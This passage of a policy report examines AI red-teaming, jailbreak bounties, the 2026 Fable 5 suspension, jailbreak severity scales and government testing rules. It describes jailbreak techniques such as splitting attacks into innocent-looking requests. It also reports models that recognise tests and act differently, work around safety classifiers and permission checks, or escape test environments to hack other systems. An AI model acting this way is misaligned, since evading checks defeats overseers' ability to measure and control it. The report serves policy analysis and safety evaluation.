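| Invited experts | A few specialists, often with inside access | Subtle flaws, which layer failed, and how long a skilled search takes | Approaches unfamiliar to a small group |
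| Bounty | Dozens or hundreds of screened applicants, paid for results | Whether a wider range of people can meet a set standard | Flaws that earn no reward, and people who won't accept the terms |
| Open competition | Anyone who signs up | Many varied attacks, and which ones spread between models | Harms too dangerous to test in public, and experts who keep their best methods private |

Invited teams can build up knowledge over several releases. Four private organisations spent over a month testing GPT-5.6. OpenAI favours testers who have worked on many of its launches because they already understand its safeguards. That familiarity saves time, but it may lead them to repeat the same kinds of attack.

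Bounties and open competitions are not always easy to tell apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, describes a "public" bounty for universal jailbreaks but limits it to researchers selected by invitation and application. Screening makes sense when the questions concern weapons, but it also excludes talented people who have no track record.

Payment rules determine what testers look for. After the first campaign rewarded long or evasive answers, Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000 and added a 5% bonus for each answer containing at least three-quarters of the detail the unprotected model gave. It also removed the credit limit on testers' queries, which had hindered honest participants.

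The choice of questions also affects the result. In the first campaign, the system answered the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. A developer could make its system look stronger by including one almost impossible question and counting an attack as successful only if it gets answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

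An open competition can produce an enormous number of attacks, as the 2025 agent competition did. But entrants choose targets by the prizes on offer, so a model that few of them attacked may look stronger than it is. Certification could sensibly begin with invited experts before release, when repairs are easiest, followed by a bounty that stays open for as long as the system is in use.

### Publicity or evidence

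*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, found that organisations differed widely in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened afterwards, and that they often left the purpose vague. It concluded that red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

Bounties are especially open to this criticism because the developer chooses the questions, defines success and decides whether to publish. "Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak" makes a good headline even if the system is unusable. The summary of the paper on Anthropic's first campaign, for example, gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% a few lines apart, and a hurried reader could easily assume that both figures describe the same system. The paper does state plainly that the tested prototype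 refused too much, and the summary calls it an early system.

A campaign deserves more trust if the organisers define success beforehand, report how many hours unsuccessful participants spent trying, and publish what they changed as a result.

The main reason to think these exercises are more than theatre is that people find faults that automated tests miss, as the human contestants did in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after further testing exposed the split requests and coded replies. The first bounty also revealed a fault that testing the classifiers alone could not have found. One tester appeared to have a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had caught the harmful reply. A programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the stop signal.

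## Whether test results held up after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days later, the company took the model offline to comply with a US government order, which followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past those safeguards. The report did not contradict the testers' main result, that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

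### What the testers had reported

On the same day, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. In one cybersecurity test, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials with its safeguards off, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the company's most capable generally available model until then. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have a much better hacking tool than Anthropic had offered the public before.

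To prevent this, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a two-stage classifier with a probe, similar to the last design in its bounty campaigns. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests the classifier blocks. Anthropic tried the safeguards on 410 runs of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model attacks the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The safeguards flagged 407, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often already done some of the work.

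Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes thousands of hours of red-teaming to the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own staff combined. The Decoder reports that external testers spent over 1,000 hours. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks soon and universal ones eventually.

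UK AISI had made considerable progress. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Anthropic's own system card, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal, which could be correct if it worked on too few kinds of task. But a reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak" would probably have guessed that the experts had made no progress.

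The public could also spend far more hours attacking the model than the testers had. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it had 200 million users and one in 100,000 of them spent an hour a day attacking it, they would put in 2,000 hours every day, and they would try things that no hired tester had thought of.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

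The first public challenge came almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model with prompts alone, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

The Amazon researchers' report had far greater consequences. Their prompts had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

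On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology with intelligence uses. The Harvard Law Review identifies the order as an "is informed" requirement, in which the Commerce Department notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

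Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said at first that it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports from a fuller review that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

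This argument is strong on what the Amazon researchers obtained but weaker on what their technique could have obtained, because Fable 5 would find easy flaws whether the bypass unlocked a little of its ability or all of it. A more informative test would use the same technique to look for flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in the Amazon report.

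The government gave most of its explanation afterwards. According to Bove, the Trump administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. CNAS quotes the administration as calling the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that a representative asked him about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story, but he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

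Neither the letter nor the reported testimony includes the evaluation's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had evidence that the bypass reached further than Anthropic says. The government may have had good reason to keep the details private, since publishing them could help attackers. Given how much more capable Mythos 5 was than earlier public models, an official who did not yet know how far the bypass reached could also reasonably have acted first and investigated afterwards. Fable 5's users, including people who used it to defend their own systems, lost access for more than two weeks. On June 26, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested.

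Lutnick eased the controls on the same day. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which he said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them, and had found the safeguards appropriate. The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the risks "now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

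### What the 99% figure describes

Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That percentage applies to one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it built the classifier. New attacks could still work, as one did after the furniture retailer's repairs. The percentage is also a rate per attempt, and a patient attacker can try many times.

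CAISI's tests are more direct evidence about the safeguards as a whole. Its researchers tested the old and new versions and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. But the assessment doesn't prove that the controls were unjustified, because safeguards can resist nearly every attack and still have one serious gap. The assessment is also general, with no success rate or number of hours, and Anthropic, the company under test, made it public.

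Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocks on basic biology questions. The new classifier was aimed at cybersecurity, so some of the biology complaints may have been about filters that Fable 5 had at launch.

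Anthropic had already set its classifiers to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant blocking many that it considered probably harmless. It calls these blocked but low-risk requests a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon bypass got into the safety margin but did not reach the harmful behaviour beyond it. Whether the safeguards failed therefore depends on the standard used. They let through something they were set to block, but Anthropic would have been willing to allow it if its classifiers could have told safe requests from dangerous ones more precisely.

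When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it began allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but continued to block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic describes a test in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count these as failures because its policy now permitted both. Under that policy, much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would probably have counted as ordinary use. Anyone comparing attack success rates from June and September would have to score both sets of replies against the same policy, or the policy change would look like a change in security.

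### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. An attack success rate would not have settled the question. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, adaptive searches succeeded about 5% of the time against Fable 5, but that rate does not measure whether any of those successes gave an attacker something that a search engine or a weaker model could not.

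In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results. The first two axes cover what the attacker gains, and the other two cover how quickly the jailbreak could lead to real attacks. The table applies the scale to the Amazon bypass, assuming Anthropic's account of it is correct, and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak.

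| Axis | What it measures | Amazon bypass | Universal jailbreak posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Zero, because weaker models found the same flaws | Top score, because it greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | Low, because it unlocked one kind of task | Top score, because it works on nearly every blocked task |
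| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attack takes | High, if it took little more than a request to fix code | Top score, because it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Unclear, because the report was private but other companies may have found similar methods | Top score, because it is public |
| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

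The Amazon bypass gets CJS-0 because it scores zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring. If it could have unlocked some of Mythos 5's special abilities, its capability score would rise and the other three axes would count. It could then reach a fairly high level, because it is easy to use and several companies found it within three days of release. The disagreement between Anthropic and the government was therefore mostly about capability gain.

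A jailbreak's severity rating depends on when it is rated as well as on the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it, but one that does so today gets CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Fable 5's jailbreaks will also become less severe as weaker models catch up, even if nobody fixes them. A jailbreak can suddenly become more severe if somebody publishes it.

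Adding up the scores may understate the danger of secret jailbreaks. If a government laboratory found the universal jailbreak listed in the table after months of specialist work and told only Anthropic, the jailbreak would score zero for discoverability, and its total might fall short of the critical level. Assessors can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for example when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. In September, Anthropic reported that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This is weaker than its June claim, since a universal jailbreak that is hard to find or use might not count as critical.

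Three of the four axes CNAS proposes roughly match Anthropic's: universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long autonomous task. That distinction would have been useful for UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which took hours to develop for single exchanges and days for agentic work. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, though a jailbreak that fails partway through a long task would presumably score lower on breadth or ease of weaponization.

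Any such scale also needs somebody to apply it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that the developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. With a shared scale, a developer would at least have to say which score it disputes. Anthropic used the four axes in its September system card, but the published framework is still labeled an early draft, and no final version seems to have appeared.

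### How a released system differs from the tested one

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in its first three months without changing the model's name. At launch, The Decoder reported, hidden safeguards made the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced these with a visible switch to an Opus model, so a certificate issued on June 9 would have described the product accurately for only about two days. Anthropic added the new cybersecurity classifier on July 1 and greatly reduced the biology blocks in August.

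UK AISI had measured the model's hacking abilities on early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Testing early gives a developer time to respond, but later training can change what a model can do and what it refuses to do. Anthropic ran most of its own tests on the final version.

The system prompt can greatly change how often a model gives harmful replies, even when the weights are the same. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often its replies did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% in the company's own chat product with a near-final version of the system prompt. The model gave harmful replies about 11 times as often without the prompt. A business that builds its own product on the model has to write its own instructions, so the higher figure may not apply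 to that product. Neither figure includes the classifiers or account monitoring, so the finished products may do better than both.

Anthropic also uses system prompts to correct problems that tests reveal. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and the company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its chat product while it worked on a fix in training. Changing the prompt is quick and sensible, but it protects only people who use that product.

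A model can also appear in several products with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for vetted customers, powers Claude Security, a code vulnerability scanner available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. A test of Fable 5.1's classifiers would not show whether the safeguards in Claude Security hold.

Attackers may combine a well-defended model with other tools. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks on known vulnerabilities. The testers never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational and hid the target and the overall aim from Fable 5.1. Six of these produced no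 working attack. In the other four, the testers got a working attack each time, but a less capable model supplied the most dangerous parts.

Anthropic expects that attackers could have done about as well with weaker models instead of Fable 5.1. If so, these attacks provide little evidence about Fable 5.1's safeguards, but the result still depends on which other models attackers can get. Even if a developer doesn't change its own system, an old test result could stop holding because someone else releases a better model with fewer safeguards. Giving a system new tools can also make a test result out of date. If the furniture retailer let its agent pay suppliers as well as customers, the original red-team report would not cover false invoices.

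Test results can hold up worst for models with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues on two Llama models, suppressing refusals inside the model was far more effective than searching for a prompt to get round them. Developers can allow for this by testing a modified version before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order and added a classifier before switching it back on. The developer of an open-weight model could do neither for copies that people had already downloaded.

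### Models that recognise tests

A test may also fail to predict behaviour after release if the model recognises the test. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised tests or reasoned about being graded, but did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Testers who read only the written reasoning would miss some cases, so Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. It found that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

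To see whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with it. This changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The result is better evidence than a simple count because it shows an effect of the awareness itself, but the model may communicate differently without acting more or less safely. Anthropic thought it unlikely that recognition of tests had seriously undermined its overall conclusions about Mythos 5, but expected the problem to grow.

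Models' belief that they are being tested seems to be affecting their choices more often. In the audits of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November as the successor to Mythos 5.1, this belief affected a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how misleading the results could be. Let *s* be the share of test cases that the model recognises, and *m* the rate of misbehaviour that the test records. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for one. All the recorded misbehaviour then comes from the 1 − *s* of cases that it did not recognise, so its rate of misbehaviour in similar real situations is:

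*m* / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 43%, the real rate is 1.75 times the measured one. GPT-5.2 could identify 98.9% of conventional test transcripts when asked. If *s* were that high, the real rate would be about 91 times the measured one, so a measured rate of 0.1% would correspond to a real rate of about 9%. This is an extreme case, because a model that can identify tests when asked may not consider the question at other times, or may not change its behaviour when it does. Some models might instead behave worse in a test, in which case the measured rate would be higher than the real one.

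Whether a model can tell it is being tested probably matters less for jailbreaks than for unprompted misbehaviour. A jailbreak looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so the model has fewer clues. A test of whether an agent will misuse its access when nobody is attacking it usually needs an invented company with invented files, which can reveal that it is a test. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately underperform. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company.

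Developers can check their conclusions against behaviour outside planned tests. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic also monitored its staff's everyday use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, usually to finish a task a user had set. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored replies. At a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 realistic cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one such workaround, even if the model could not tell a test from real work.

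## What governments require before release today

The US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No US law had required the company to get permission before releasing the model. Most other governments, with China the main exception, also let developers decide whether to release a model, even if they require testing or a published account of it.

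| | United States (federal) | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) | China (generative AI measures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Closed models above a classified threshold | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 training operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
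| Testing required | None; developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access | No set test; developers publish their methods and a summary of results | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | A security assessment with minimum numbers of questions |
| Who tests | Federal officials | The developer, and outsiders if it chooses | The provider, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code of Practice; the Commission can also test | The provider or an assessor it hires, then regulators |
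| Who sees the results | The government and the developer | The public sees a summary | The Commission's AI Office | Regulators |
| Can the government stop a release? | Not under the 2026 order, but it has used export controls to withdraw models | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but no prior approval is needed | Yes |
| Pass mark | None published | None | None in law; signatories of the Code set their own limits | Yes, including acceptable answers to 90% of sampled questions |

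### The US reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closer to a federal red-teaming requirement than anything since. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to give the government their red-team test results and describe how they protected the model's weights. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

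The order did not require an independent evaluator or a minimum result, so a company could report that its safeguards had failed and still release the model. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

Trump signed a new order on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

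The first was a classified set of benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and uses these benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

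The government has access to the model for up to 30 days, and this period comes before the partners' access. A developer that allowed the full 30 days and then gave its partners a two-week preview would have to hand over the model about six weeks before launch.

The order does not require anyone to red-team a model's safeguards. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, so the NSA could designate a model as covered without anyone trying to jailbreak it. They measure only hacking ability, although a model could be dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology.

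The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but refused to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials showed the framework to a wider group of companies, who could not photograph or scan it. Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from people who were briefed on it.

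Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials, rather than a single agency, take part in the review. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release, which would reduce the risk that later training makes the results outdated.

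A month later, on September 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start the process or who would review their models. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents involving unreleased models, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

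Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because developers could train on them if they were published. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, since publishing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it would not help anyone cheat on the tests.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they were considering adding these models. Adding them would still not cover a Chinese developer that declined to take part. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which matters much less to firms in China.

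### CAISI's part in testing

CAISI carries out much of the federal government's unclassified testing of AI models, but it doesn't license them. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that a September order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Since the order, CAISI has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

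CAISI's official duties, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. They do not include approving or blocking releases. The June order has the NSA decide which models are covered. It requires the agencies that design the process only to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

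In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of those versions measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. The announcement does not specify how many of the evaluations tested capabilities and how many tested safeguards.

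CAISI also has a small budget. Members of Congress put its allocation at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a current figure of $11 million and a request for $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not approved as of June. At $2 per GPU hour, repeating OpenAI's 700,000-hour automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost $1.4 million, about an eighth of CAISI's annual budget. Without more money, CAISI could not run a search of that size on every frontier model and would have to depend on developers for computing power or results.

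### Whether the result is licensing

Section 3(c) of the June order rules out using that section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Adam Conner (2026) argues that the government has created a "de facto" licensing system anyway. Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

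In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argued in August that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open it to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

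Conner also worries that the secret criteria could allow abuse. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. He does not claim that either has happened, and he concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

Some commentators on the right agree with him about licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases proved its author right to have called the order an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed it. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

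An opposing legal analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the order describes its key provisions as voluntary. The administration could not lawfully require permits without statutory support, and courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. In the same journal, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticises the order for building the framework of a workable system but failing to make it mandatory.

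Another argument is that staged releases were already normal. *Expert Insights*, from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, presents the order as standardising programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders a model before the public gets it. On this view, GPT-5.6's limited preview differed from earlier ones mainly in who suggested it.

The legal argument is weaker in practice. Courts can block an unlawful order only if somebody challenges it, and a company that agrees to a request has little to challenge. The government also has other powers. Its letter to Anthropic relied on export control laws, which Section 3(c) does not restrict.

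But Conner's main evidence comes from two cases in June, before the framework existed. They show that the government can delay or withdraw a model, but not that it will decide on every release. A better test would be whether the government retaliates if a leading developer declines the review and releases a covered model.

Even if Conner is right, the system lacks most of what a certificate needs. The government has published neither the decision rule nor the standard a model must meet, and it does not say what the reviewers tested. The public can't tell from a model's release whether officials tried to jailbreak it, found a weakness they considered tolerable, or looked only at its hacking ability.

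### State laws on publication and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for publishing a false account or ignoring the framework, but the law gives no official the power to hold back a model.

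Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. That helps explain why state laws did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Axios noted.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

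California's legislators considered independent audits but dropped them from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois' SB 315 includes them. An audit can establish whether a developer carried out the tests it promised and reported them honestly, which the public can't learn from the developer's own summary. But an audit is not a red-team exercise, and if the developer's framework promised only a weak test, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the framework had been followed.

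### The European Union's duty to test

Among these jurisdictions, only the EU writes adversarial testing of frontier models directly into law. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

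The Act does not set an attempt budget, an attack success rate or a list of attacks. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the Code is optional, but doing so gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and promise not to release a model that exceeds them. They give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The Code asks for more outside testing than any US law described here, but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach opposite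 decisions about release and both comply with the Code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need approval before release, so these powers will mostly apply to models already in use.

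The Commission's first major use of these powers may concern how AI agents behaved during testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion seems to apply if the agents were running on unreleased models inside a company's laboratory.

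One possible reply is that Article 2 does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and the systems the agents attacked were real. But the Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an unplanned escape. A stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Article 55 may still apply only once a company has a model on the market, so the outcome could depend on which model was running and how closely it was related to a released one.

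If the lawyers are right, the EU could require red-teaming of a finished product but would have little power over dangerous tests of the models that preceded it.

### China's filing and Australia's proposal

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulators. The filing works more like an approval, because the provider has to wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it. The measures don't cover research models or internal tools that the public can't use.

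TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that regulators used for these assessments, sets pass marks. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of them, and the model must answer at least 90% acceptably. In separate refusal tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since built on the document.

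The limit on false refusals is a sensible feature that the American and European rules lack. But the 90% mark would be far too low for serious weapons risks, since a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. It makes more sense for the risks on China's list, which starts with violations of "core socialist values" and includes discrimination and infringement of privacy. China's process has the clearest pass mark of the four, but the mark is a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks because the provider writes its own question bank and a fixed list of questions leaves out adaptive attacks.

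Australia does not yet require independent evaluations, though there is a proposal to make them mandatory. In an earlier proposal, published in September 2024, the government set out ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. They included testing before release and a conformity assessment by the developer, an independent body or a regulator. In December 2025, the government decided in its *National AI Plan* to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

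### Published results, but no pass rate

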